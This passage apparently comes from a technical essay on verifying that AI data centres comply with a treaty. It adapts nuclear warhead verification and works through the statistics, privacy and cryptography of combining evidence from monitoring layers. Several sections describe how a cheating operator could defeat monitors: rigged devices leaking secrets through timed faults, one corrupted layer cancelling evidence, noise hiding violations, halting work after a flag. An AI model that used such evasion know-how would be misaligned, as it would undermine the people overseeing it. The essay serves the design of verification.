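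The reference problem has only procedural solutions. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes one in which inspectors and hosts visit a missile base unannounced and take a weapon at random. The weapon is probably authentic because a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles.

Other groups have since used different physical methods. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), a physical version of a hash protects the design without electronics or software. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and keeps a private record of how each one scatters laser light. Still, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) concluded that nobody had fully worked out an optimal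 protocol.

### Looking for a template in a data centre

Some of this experience applies directly to AI. Inspectors could first run monitors on public models with every reading visible, then switch to a restricted display. The designs by Cankaya and by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already include the last-minute choice, because the verifier picks the hashes or training steps to audit after the prover has committed to them.

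Preloading is harder to copy for AI verification. It works because bubble counts add up and the noise in the total depends only on $N_{max}$. Electrical power also adds up, so an operator could run a dummy load to keep a building's consumption at an agreed constant level. But power fluctuations don't follow a Poisson distribution. They differ between training and serving users, so they could reveal the kind of work even when the average was flat. The operator could also adjust the dummy load during the measurement to mask hidden work, whereas a host can't change a preload after the inspector has chosen where it goes.

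The larger difference is that AI work is harder to check against a reference. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, so an inspector who trusts one can check the rest against it. AI developers seldom repeat a training run exactly, and the work of serving users changes from minute to minute. A recording of a site's declared work can serve as a reference, but the tests on AI chips showed that an operator can contaminate it. The problem resembles that of the empty containers, which all match one another.

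Re-running a declared job solves part of this problem, since the declaration supplies a template for that one job. A match proves that the operator described the job truthfully, but not that the treaty allows it. No comparison can find a job that the operator never declared, just as the warhead protocol can't find warheads hidden elsewhere.

Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit large numbers of identical items, while attributes suit items that differ but share certain features. AI workloads are of the second kind, so inspectors would probably have to rely on attributes, such as total operations or a score on a risk evaluation. Negotiators would again have to choose thresholds that neither reveal the real values nor let through the equivalent of seven small lumps of plutonium.

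## What does each extra bit of disclosure buy, and what does it reveal?

A warhead display with red and green lights could also have had an amber one for readings too close to the threshold to call. The amber light would have given both inspectors and spies a little more information. AI verification layers involve the same tradeoff, and for simple layers it is possible to quantify both the added information for inspectors and the added leakage.

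### A third answer

Suppose again that a violation raises each layer's reading by a small amount $\mu$. A layer now reports "fail" when its reading is above $c$, "pass" when it is below $-c$, and "inconclusive" in between. The verifier scores each fail as +1, each pass as −1 and each inconclusive report as 0, then adds up the scores.

A violation raises a layer's chance of failing by about $\mu\varphi(c)$ and lowers its chance of passing by the same amount, so its average contribution rises by $2\mu\varphi(c)$. At a compliant site, the variance of that contribution is the chance that the layer reports something other than "inconclusive", which is $2(1-\Phi(c))$. Squaring the rise, dividing by the variance and comparing the result with the $\mu^2$ of the full reading gives the efficiency:

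$$e_3 = \frac{[2\varphi(c)]^2}{2(1-\Phi(c))\,\mu^2}\,\mu^2 = \frac{2\varphi(c)^2}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

At $c = 0$ no reading is inconclusive, and the formula gives $2/\pi$, the efficiency of an ordinary pass or fail. Efficiency is highest, at 81%, when $c$ is about 0.61. For a compliant layer, the result is then "inconclusive" 46% of the time, and "pass" and "fail" 27% of the time each.

| Possible answers | Evidence kept | Layers needed to replace one that shares its score | Most that one report can reveal |
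|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.57 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 81% | 1.23 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 88% | 1.13 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 97% | 1.04 | 3 bits |

The third answer adds 17 percentage points and the fourth adds 7. The next four add about 8 between them.

Statisticians have known these proportions for a long time. *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) credits Cox with studying in 1957 how much information survives when a bell curve is cut into groups. Radio astronomers use nearly the same figures for how much of the signal-to-noise ratio survives. *Spectrometers and Polyphase Filterbanks in Radio Astronomy* (Price, 2016) recounts that the field's first digital spectrometer recorded each sample as a single bit, which keeps 64% of the ratio, and still found the first evidence of hydroxyl between the stars. Two bits keep 88% and three keep 96%.

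A third answer helps even more if governments insist on a strict "fail". A layer that fails only readings above 2.33 keeps 7% of the evidence from a weak signal. If it also reports "inconclusive" for readings between 1.28 and 2.33, which a compliant layer produces on 9% of days, it keeps 35%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the lower boundary, since a single threshold at 1.28 would keep 34%. But the third answer lets governments use that boundary without failing every reading above it.

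### Three answers from five layers

In the five-layer example, adding the scores detected 84.8% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the best vote detected 68.0%. Suppose instead that each layer reports "pass" below 0.33, "fail" above 1.63 and "inconclusive" in between, and the verifier raises the alarm when fails outnumber passes. The verifier then flags 0.99% of compliant sites and detects 77.7% of violations, which closes more than half of the gap between the vote and the summed scores.

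| Report from one layer | Compliant site | Violating site | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 63% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Inconclusive | 32% | 43% | 1.35 |
| Fail | 5% | 45% | 8.7 |

If all five layers read 1.2, the 3-of-5 vote produced five passes, which was strong evidence of compliance. With three possible answers, all five reports are inconclusive. They still don't trigger an alarm, but they are 4.5 times as probable at a violating site as at a compliant one. The full readings would be 29 times as probable, so the verifier still underestimates the evidence of a violation but is no longer wrongly reassured.

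### Twenty questions

A yes/no answer reveals at most one bit, which is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. A report with $m$ possible values reveals at most $\log_2 m$ bits, and $n$ such reports reveal at most $n\log_2 m$. The average can be much lower. A layer that reports daily and fails 1% of the time reveals about 0.08 bits a day, or 30 bits a year, because its answer is almost always the expected one.

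The bound protects a secret only if the verifier's questions are limited. Suppose the secret is a model's parameter count, which is below 10 trillion, and the verifier may ask whether the count exceeds any number it chooses. The verifier first asks whether the count exceeds 5 trillion. If it does, the next question is whether it exceeds 7.5 trillion, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about 10 billion parameters, or 1/1,024 of the original.

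Ten evenly spaced thresholds agreed in advance would only place the model in one of eleven ranges, and a single threshold would place it in one of two. But questions agreed in advance can still reveal a lot. A treaty annex could list "Is the first binary digit of the number 1?", "Is the second?" and so on, and the answers to ten of them would reveal as much as the search.

In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a language model inside a trusted execution environment reads the prover's private files and answers a limited number of questions. It may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the verifier never receives an explanation. With four possible answers, each reveals at most 2 bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits a session, too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key. Four sessions would be enough in principle, so the prover would have to count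 questions across sessions. The time an answer takes can also reveal information. Rowstron suggests sending every answer after a fixed delay, such as 20 minutes, but the prototype does not do this.

Taking away the verifier's freedom to choose questions shouldn't reduce detection much. Kazemi and colleagues prove that layers gain at most a factor of about four by adapting to earlier reports, and this covers the verifier's case, but the proof applies to a choice between two fully specified hypotheses. The paper also notes that for some other statistical problems, researchers have proved that letting later reports depend on earlier ones does reduce the number of readings needed. An inspector who doesn't know what a violation would look like may be facing one of those problems.

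### The same question every day

Repeating the same question reveals only one bit in total if the secret is an exact, unchanging number. But if the readings are noisy and a site's average power draw is near the threshold, the layer reports a fail on some days and a pass on others, and the share of fails shows where the average lies.

From 100 daily readings, a verifier could estimate the average to within 0.10 standard deviations. It follows from the efficiencies that the error would be 0.11 with three possible answers per day and about 0.125 with only pass or fail, if the threshold is at the average. With a pass/fail threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average, the error would be 0.37. The same calculation applies whether the reading shifted because of a hidden training run or because the operator won a large customer, so a three-answer report keeps 81% of the evidence in either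 case.

For this reason the number of bits is a poor measure of what a prover gives away. Twelve bits could be twelve one-bit reports, six two-bit reports or four three-bit reports, each on an independent reading. For weak signals, the twelve reports are equivalent to 7.6 full readings, the six to 5.3 and the four to 3.9. *On Quantizer Design for Distributed Bayesian Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2014) proves a similar result for estimating a quantity with a fixed total number of bits. When the quantity's spread is less than about 0.7 times that of the noise, the best arrangement is for every sensor to send one bit. In that case, a prover who negotiates a cap on total bits and then accepts many one-bit sensors has chosen the arrangement that reveals the most about the quantity they all measure.

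### Refusals and faults

A pass/fail check has a third outcome if the prover may decline to answer. If, for example, compliant provers refuse 2% of requests, perhaps to protect military work, and cheating ones refuse 40%, then a refusal is 20 times as probable under a violation and should raise a 1% suspicion of cheating to about 17%. Cheating provers will refuse if the treaty ignores refusals, but if it counts them as failures, some compliant provers will have to either reveal a secret or be accused of cheating.

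Refusals can also leak secrets. A prover that answers most questions about a model's size but declines one shows the verifier which answer may be sensitive. It can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of question to refuse, and refusing all of them whatever the answer is.

An answer can also fail to arrive because of a fault. In Cankaya's evaluation environment, the verifier's computer works on the prover's unencrypted data, and nothing leaves until the other computers agree with its verdict. If the verifier's computer were rigged, it could give a wrong verdict whenever a certain bit of the model's weights was 1. The comparison would then block the result, and the verifier outside would learn the bit from whether a result arrived. Cankaya takes the idea for this attack from earlier work by Yen and Joye. He proposes that the two sides agree on a rate of faults above which the prover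 may suspect an attack.

Suppose there are 10,000 audits a year and honest equipment fails one audit in 1,000. The parties should then expect ten faults a year, and honest equipment would exceed an annual budget of 20 only about once in 600 years.

Cankaya puts the leak at one bit per fault, but a rigged computer that remembered a secret between audits could leak more by choosing when to fail. A single fault could fall in any one of 1,024 audits, so its position can convey ten bits. Twenty faults among 10,000 audits could convey about 205 bits, minus any garbled by genuine faults. Wiping the computers' memory after each audit would make this harder.

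That is a negligible part of a model with trillions of parameters, but it is most of an encryption key. Cankaya warns that a leak of even fewer than ten bits from this environment could matter, because the environment handles weights, customer data and training data, but does not say what budget would be acceptable.

### Blurring the score

Instead of rounding a score, a prover could add random noise to it. If the noise has a standard deviation of $s$, measured in units of the reading's ordinary scatter, the score keeps $1/(1+s^2)$ of the evidence. For a weak signal, noise with $s = 0.76$ loses as much evidence as a well-placed pass/fail threshold, $s = 0.48$ loses as much as reporting one of three answers, and $s = 3.6$ loses as much as a threshold at 2.33. In the five-layer example, adding noise with $s = 1$ to every score would cut detection from 84.8% to 52%, which is worse than the vote.

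The usual formal standard for such noise is differential privacy. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, state it for a random procedure $T$ applied to a set of records. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record, and any group $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[T(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[T(x')\in S]$$

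With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one record can make any output at most 11% more probable, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ at most about 2.7 times as probable. An ordinary pass or fail is not differentially private for any $\varepsilon$, because changing one record can move the reading across the threshold, which changes the answer with certainty.

The definition suits some rules much better than others. If each record is one customer's activity, an inspector can learn about the whole site while learning almost nothing about any customer. But if each record is a computing job, and the violation is a single forbidden job, the same guarantee hides the violation. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and $\varepsilon = 1$, the inequality implies that adding that job can raise the chance of an alarm to at most 2.7%, whatever test the inspector uses.

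A prover that trusts nobody to handle its readings would have to add noise to each one before it left the layer. This stricter condition is called local differential privacy. The simplest method is to flip the pass/fail answer at random with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this flips 27% of answers, and the share of evidence kept from a weak signal falls from 64% to 14%. In the five-layer example, the only k-of-n rule that can then keep false alarms at or below 1% requires all five layers to fail, and it detects 11% of violations.

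*Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (Pensia, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) shows that under strong local privacy ($\varepsilon$ up to 1), the layer's reports, however detailed, can't reduce the number of readings this crude method needs by more than a constant factor.

Noise can also change where the threshold should be. In the imaginary traffic check described earlier, a layer that failed only forbidden traffic needed about 230 readings, and one that also failed heavy traffic needed about 6,800. With random flipping at $\varepsilon = 1$, the first layer needs about 100,000 readings and the second about 32,000. The first layer needed so few readings without noise because compliant sites never failed, but random flips make them fail 27% of the time.

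Pensia and colleagues also ask how weak the guarantee must be before privacy adds only a constant-factor overhead. For the strict version of this check, $e^{\varepsilon}$ would have to be around 100. A given report could then be 100 times as likely under one reading as under another, so the guarantee would protect little.

Adding noise once, after combining the evidence, costs far less. Canonne and colleagues prove that the best private test, up to constant factors, adds up the scores, limits how much any one record can contribute, and adds a small amount of noise to the total. For a check that fails 55% of the time under violation and 45% under compliance, the number of readings needed is of the order of

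$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha\varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the difference of 0.1. Without privacy only the $1/\alpha^2$ term remains. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise roughly doubles the number, from 100 to 200. Flipping each answer separately would need about $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, or 10,000. When the evidence is a rare decisive clue, even the pooled method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many readings, because it limits the influence of the few records that matter.

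Rival states would also need to agree on who generates the random noise. A prover that controlled the noise could use it to hide a violation, and a verifier that knew the noise could subtract it. Both would have to contribute to each draw so that neither could predict the result. Repeated reports also weaken the protection, since ten reports with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each guarantee only $\varepsilon = 1$ together.

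### What a score would give away

How much a score exposes depends on the layer. In the five-layer example the ideal score is $1.5x - 1.125$, so anyone who has the score can calculate the reading. A power meter that reported such a score would reveal the site's power draw, from which a rival could estimate how busy the chips were, when customers were active and when a large job began. A layer that condenses a month of logs into one number exposes much less.

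Model size may be visible too. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model acting as inspector classified the kind of work and the size of the model from power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature. The scores that led Karvonen and colleagues to discover that two companies were using outdated conversation templates would have interested a competitor as much as an inspector.

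States might therefore prefer one bit even when they accept the statistics, partly because a rigged device could hide a message in the extra digits. For a weak signal, three well-chosen bits hold 97% of the evidence. If a layer sent its score as a 32-bit number, the other 29 bits would add almost nothing to detection, and a malicious device could fill them with stolen data. Unrounded scores would also cause disputes in an environment like Cankaya's, where separately built computers must produce identical outputs, because the last digits might differ between computers. Rounding scores to a few levels mostly removes both problems.

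Allowing more than two possible answers doesn't remove the need to negotiate the boundaries between them. Three possible answers require two boundaries and eight require seven, and four years into the Trilateral Initiative the parties still had not agreed on a single mass threshold.

A treaty could instead require scores only when the one-bit reports look suspicious, in line with the "escalating levels of disclosure" that Cankaya wants the parties to agree on in advance. For the five layers, the designers could lower each threshold to 0.69, so that three or more layers fail on 10% of compliant days and in 94% of violations. The layers would release their scores only when that happened, and the verifier would accuse only if the scores summed to more than 5.20. This keeps false accusations at or below 1% and detects at least 78% of violations, about as many as reporting three answers every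 day. The prover would still hand over its scores on one compliant day in ten, and would need to be sure that the verifier could not deliberately trigger these releases.

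## Can the evidence be combined before anything is disclosed?

Under the staged scheme just described, the prover discloses its scores on one in ten compliant days so that the verifier can add them. The prover could keep them private if equipment that both sides accept added the layers' scores inside the confidentiality boundary, compared the total with a limit, and released only a single pass or fail.

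In the five-layer example, this verdict detects 84.8% of violations with 1% false alarms, compared with 68.0% for the best vote, and it discloses at most one bit instead of five. Under the 3-of-5 vote, each layer fails a compliant site 10.6% of the time, so the five reports reveal an average of about 2.4 bits a day, compared with about 0.08 for the combined verdict.

The vote loses evidence because each layer applies a threshold before its score is added to the others. Secrecy does not explain the difference in detection, since both schemes disclose only passes and fails. Reducing the total to a pass or fail afterwards loses no detection power, as with a verifier that relies on a single layer.

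The same reasoning applies over time, so a device that kept a running total and reported once would need fewer days of readings than one that reported pass or fail each day.

### Proving that a hidden total is under the limit

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a proof that lets one software agent show another that a number is within a limit without revealing the number. The test case was a trading agent proving that a client's order did not exceed the client's cap. Applied to the five layers, it would work like this:

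1. Each instrument rounds its score $s_i$ to whole thousandths and publishes a commitment $C_i = s_iG + r_iH$. $G$ and $H$ are public constants from a mathematical group in which this sum is easy to compute and practically impossible to undo. The random number $r_i$ hides the score.
2. The verifier adds the five commitments. Because of their form, the result is a commitment to the sum of the scores.
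3. The verifier subtracts that result from $LG$, where $L$ is the limit. This gives a commitment to $L - (s_1 + \dots + s_5)$.
4. The prover proves that this hidden number lies between 0 and $2^{32}$.

In the five-layer example, the limit of 5.20 on the summed readings corresponds to 2.178 on the summed scores, so $L$ is 2,178. On the day when all five layers read 1.2, each score is 675 and the hidden number is $2{,}178 - 3{,}375 = -1{,}197$. This arithmetic treats a negative number as an enormous positive one, so the prover cannot complete step 4, and its failure to produce a proof raises the alarm. The vote gave five passes on the same day.

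Gopalakrishna made a 32-bit proof of this kind in 6.2 milliseconds and checked it in 1.0 milliseconds on one ordinary virtual processor. The proof is 608 bytes.

The total also needs protection against out-of-range entries. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026), which is about proving how much an institution owes its customers, adds a proof that every entry is within a fixed range, so that the sum can't overflow. Without a similar check, someone who rigged one layer could commit to a score of minus a million and cancel out the other four.

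None of this shows that the committed scores are true. Gopalakrishna considers this, rather than the time needed to make a proof, the main limitation of the method. The suggested remedy is for the source of the data, here the instrument, to sign the commitment. Both governments would also have to sign the limit and the scoring formula beforehand, because otherwise the prover would set a generous limit.

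A meter built by the verifier could also leak information through its choice of random numbers, by trying one $r_i$ after another until the first digits of the commitment encoded something it had collected inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues address a similar problem with the random fields in network traffic by having both sides generate them together in a coin-flip protocol, so that neither controls the outcome.

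A large quantum computer could let a prover fake a total, but it could not uncover old scores, because these commitments hide them perfectly. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) computes the same kind of sum using commitments designed to resist quantum computers. Each bank proves that its past transactions plus the new one still leave a positive balance.

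Proving the total takes little computation, but proving that a score follows from the evidence may take a lot. A power meter's score takes one multiplication and one subtraction, while a score that depends on re-running a language model requires a proof of the whole re-run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists recent systems. zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens. The firm Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, about twenty times faster per token, though the two systems' settings differ too much for a strict comparison.

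Even the slower speed is enough for spot checks. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, and sets aside 100 chips for proofs. Those chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

Training is further off. Baker and colleagues quoted an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their sampling design to add only 2–10% to the developer's training costs, not counting the work of making the proofs. But the prototype of that design is about three years away.

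### Splitting the scores into shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from inputs that each keeps secret. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes it for rival states that want to reduce their stockpiles of software exploits without showing them to each other. The parties should learn no more than if they all privately gave their inputs to an honest outsider who announced only the result.

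Adding scores is the easy case. Suppose the prover, the verifier and a third country each have one computer. An instrument with a score of 675 splits it into three random-looking numbers that add up to 675 once multiples of 10,000 are dropped, and sends one to each computer. A second instrument does the same with a score of 900.

| | Prover's computer | Verifier's computer | Third country's computer | Total |
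|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 8,214 | 5,037 | 7,424 | 675 |
| Second score | 3,310 | 6,120 | 1,470 | 900 |
| Each computer's sum | 1,524 | 1,157 | 8,894 | 1,575 |

Each computer sees only numbers that could stand for any score, but the three sums add up to the right total. Comparing that total with the limit takes a longer exchange of messages, because the computers have to do it without any of them seeing the total.

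According to *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), some protocols protect data only against parties who try to peek but still follow the rules, while others keep it private even if some parties cheat. Governments would need the latter. The report also notes that Danish beet auctions have used this kind of share splitting, so the method has worked outside the laboratory, though with far less at stake.

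A protocol that tolerates cheating still accepts false inputs, so the instruments again have to sign their measurements. Cankaya also wants no confidential data to leave the site, even encrypted. That rules out sending shares abroad, so all three computers would have to be inside the facility.

### Sending the evidence into a protected chip

A trusted execution environment can combine the evidence and check the result in one place. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a protected program whose code both can read. Both check the chip's signed report that it is running that code, then send in their balances. The program outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. A program can compare a total score with a limit in the same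 way.

Their pilot tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on safety questions that Google was not allowed to see. The test ran inside a protected Nvidia H100 chip, which held both the model's weights and the questions and released only summary results. The protection slows the computation by less than 5%. The 2024 pilot with Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five sample questions.

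Besides adding scores, the program could compare the original measurements and find mismatches, such as unexplained power use, that no single layer's score contains. But the guarantee fails if the chipmaker and whoever hosts the machine work together, and the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so outsiders have to trust the chipmaker about them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers, adds that these chips offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks and do not yet suit the largest models. The size limit matters only for re-running models, because adding five scores needs almost no computing.

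### Cankaya's evaluation environment as a place to add scores

Cankaya avoids shared trust in any chip by having each side bring its own. The evaluation environment described earlier would contain at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each built from different parts. The whole installation might fill as few as three server racks. Cankaya designed it to re-run and screen computing jobs and does not discuss adding the layers' scores, but it can run any program that the parties approve. A monthly check on a site could go like this:

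1. The verifier sends in its challenge over a one-way optical link. It covers all the month's meter readings, which are small and already hashed, and a random sample of the declared computing jobs.
2. Each cluster checks the prover's data against the hashes and re-runs the sampled jobs. It can hand the heavy arithmetic to fast chips that nobody trusts, because a simple controller gives those chips the inputs and withholds the answer the prover claimed. A rigged chip that doesn't know the claimed answer can't fake a match.
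3. Each cluster converts all the results into scores in whole numbers, so that rounding can't cause a dispute, and compares the total with the limit. One answer leaves if the clusters agree.

The sampled jobs can contribute a score like any other layer. If 0.1% of declarations were false, 3,000 random checks would all come out clean only 5% of the time, so a clean sample adds $\ln 0.05 = -3.0$ to the total for that kind of violation. A clean sample of 300 would add only −0.3. If the layers voted pass or fail instead, either sample would count as a single pass.

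The hashes also let the verifier re-examine old readings later. Cankaya points out that someone hiding a violation today would have to guess what patterns next year's software can find. If analysts discover that cheats concentrate their traces in one layer, the environment can score last year's readings again with a better formula, which would be impossible if all it had were five passes from a vote.

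Ten new analyses of a site's stored evidence, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, could together flag up to 10% of compliant sites, so the parties would have to agree in advance how to divide one false-alarm allowance among the analyses. Each new answer also reveals a little more information. By Baker and colleagues' figures, storing customers' data for a month costs about 0.02% as much as processing it with a large model, so storing it for five years would cost around 1%.

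### One fault that defeats every layer

Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to verify compliance alone, so that a flaw in one leaves the others standing. A device that adds the scores gives a cheat one target. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the prover has found a way to make the device always report a pass, and that there is no common flaw in five layers that vote separately. If the violation continues and each month's readings are independent, the chance that it is still undetected is:

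| Months | Scores added, 5% chance of a defeated device | 3-of-5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 32% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.1% |

The sum is better at first because it makes better use of each month's readings. After three months the vote is better, because noise averages out over time but a defeated device stays defeated. Independence therefore matters more than efficiency for slow violations. Cankaya's design reduces the 5%, since the prover would have to fool the verifier's own cluster, but all the clusters run the same agreed scoring formula, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

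A sum is also more exposed than a vote to one corrupted instrument. Suppose the prover controls one of the five layers:

| Reading that the corrupted layer always gives | Detection rate, scores added | Detection rate, 3-of-5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0, an ordinary compliant reading | 66% | 47% |
| −1 | 46% | 47% |
| −3 | 14% | 47% |

When scores are summed, a corrupted layer can pull down the total and cancel evidence from the honest layers, whereas in a vote it can do nothing worse than pass. A floor under each score limits this effect. If every reading below −1 counted as −1, the last row would be about as good as the middle one, and little would be lost because a violating site rarely produces readings that low.

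### Agreeing on what a violation looks like

To compute a score, the device needs to know how likely each reading would be if there were a violation, so the two governments have to describe in advance how one of them might cheat. They may find that harder than agreeing on five thresholds. An operator would also have reason to argue for a formula that gives little weight to whichever layer worries it most.

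The device could instead compute one total for each kind of violation and raise the alarm if any total exceeds its limit. If it splits the 1% false-alarm allowance equally between two kinds, it still detects at least 78% of violations that match one of them as strongly as in the five-layer example. With ten kinds, that minimum falls to 60%, so checking for many kinds of violation can lose most of the gain from adding the evidence.

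The verifier could also keep the formula secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. A prover that doesn't know the formula's weights can't tailor a violation to evade it. But the prover would want to see the formula tested on data from sites that both sides accept as compliant, to confirm that it flags only 1% of them.

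### Evidence that the verifier holds

A verifying government won't load its secret evidence, such as informants' reports and intercepted messages, into a machine in its rival's data centre. It can combine that evidence with the verdict afterwards. In the five-layer example, a fail multiplies the odds of cheating by 85, and a pass multiplies them by 0.15.

This brings back part of the original problem. A total just under the limit is almost nine times as probable under a violation as under compliance, but the verifier sees only a pass and becomes less suspicious. Suppose the verifier initially puts the probability of a violation at 5%, and an informant's report raises it to 51%. A pass then lowers it to 14%, although the hidden total might have justified raising it to 90%.

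Multi-party computation can avoid this, because the verifier can also have a secret input. The verifier would turn the informant's report into a score and enter it as a sixth layer, and the prover would learn only the verdict. The prover could not check that score, so the treaty would have to cap it. With a cap of 1, a verifier that dishonestly entered the maximum every time would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.1%. Without a cap, the verifier could cause an alarm whenever it liked, or work out the prover's total by varying its entry between rounds.

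Interviews are easier to handle because both sides know what the staff said, although any score for an interview would be a negotiated guess.

### Which layer objected?

Engineers can't tell from a single fail which instrument to examine, and the kinds of failed audit described earlier need different responses. One solution is for each layer to keep reporting its own verdict alongside the combined one, on separate equipment. This would also preserve some of the independence that Baker and colleagues want.

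The extra verdicts use up false alarms if they can trigger an accusation. With five layers at a 1% false-alarm rate each and the combined verdict at 1%, up to 5.9% of compliant sites would fail something. To keep the overall rate at or below 1%, the parties can split the allowance. The third row is the even split described earlier:

| False alarms allowed to the sum | False alarms allowed to each layer | Detection rate, violation spread over five layers | Detection rate, violation in one unknown layer |
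|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 85% | 20% |
| 0.9% | 0.02% | at least 84% | at least 43% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | at least 78% | at least 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | at least 60% | at least 67% |

Giving the separate verdicts a tenth of the allowance more than doubles detection of concentrated violations and lowers detection of other violations by about one percentage point.

If the separate verdicts are only for diagnosis, they need no allowance, and the device can withhold them unless the combined verdict is a fail. Rowstron's AI auditor, which runs inside a protected chip, similarly keeps its supporting evidence private unless sharing it is strictly necessary.

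### A sensitive screening test and a strict follow-up

Disclosure can also depend on how suspicious the evidence looks. Suppose a treaty covers 100 data centres, each is checked monthly with the five layers, and everyone complies. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier would make about 12 false accusations a year, and no agreement would survive that for long. Cutting the rate to 0.05% would reduce this to about one every 20 months, but the checks would then detect only 53% of violations.

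A two-stage scheme does much better. The screening test adds the five scores and flags a site if the total exceeds a threshold that compliant sites exceed in 5% of months. A flag only triggers a follow-up test of a second batch of evidence from the same month, which is as informative as the first and has independent errors. The verifier accuses the site if the second batch fails this test, which has a 1% false-alarm rate.

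| Scheme | Combined false-alarm rate | False accusations a year | Follow-ups a year | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, usual limit | 1% | 12 | 0 | 85% |
| One test, strict limit | 0.05% | 0.6 | 0 | 53% |
| Screening at 5%, follow-up at 1% | 0.05% | 0.6 | 60 | 81% |
| Screening at 5%, follow-up at 20% | 1% | 12 | 60 | 95% |

The scheme in the third row detects nearly as many violations as the one in the first row and makes one-twentieth as many false accusations. The verifier collects or opens the second batch in only 60 of the 1,200 monthly checks.

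The follow-up has to use new evidence. Releasing the scores behind the screening verdict would help find a broken meter, but no re-analysis of those five readings could detect more than 84.8% of these violations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The staged scheme at the end of the previous section has this limit because its later step uses the same day's readings.

A prover could also stop the forbidden work as soon as it saw a flag, so a fresh measurement would find nothing. The second batch should therefore be data the prover has already committed to and the verifier has not yet opened. If 0.02% of a site's declarations were false, a routine check of 3,000 sampled jobs would have a 45% chance of finding at least one false declaration. Opening 30,000 jobs from the same month after a flag would raise that chance to 99.8%.

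Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) propose the same order of events for warheads in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. A state would first commit to a complete list of its sites and weapons, then reveal it piece by piece as inspections and diplomacy progress.

In nuclear safeguards, an ambiguous result is already a reason to investigate further. According to Baker and colleagues, a common response is to measure a plant's whole inventory of nuclear material again, which is slow and expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in its 2022 safeguards glossary that it can set a required chance of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium, within a given period. It then chooses inspections that together meet that target, so a single activity can be fairly weak. In the glossary's example, inspectors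 check fresh fuel with only a 50% chance of finding a gross defect.

The agency also judges a country by evaluating together all the information it has, which it can do because operators show it their accounts. An AI verifier would have to leave that evaluation to a device or protocol, at least until a flag justified asking for more information.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first request an explanation, then concentrate its sampling on the suspicious site, and then ask for tests with more detailed output. They warn that even a few kilobytes of test output could reveal an algorithm. After that, people could examine the prover's declarations, and the prover's own staff would go first. The verifier's inspectors would read the code only as a last resort, because that would give up confidentiality altogether. In an emergency, the verifier could also demand that the site switch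 off its chips during the investigation.

If one monthly check in a hundred covers a real violation, a screening flag means a 16% chance of cheating, so about five flags in six would be false alarms. The treaty would therefore have to treat a screening flag as routine, and each government would have to resist announcing it as an accusation. A failed follow-up is much stronger evidence, raising the chance of cheating to 94%.
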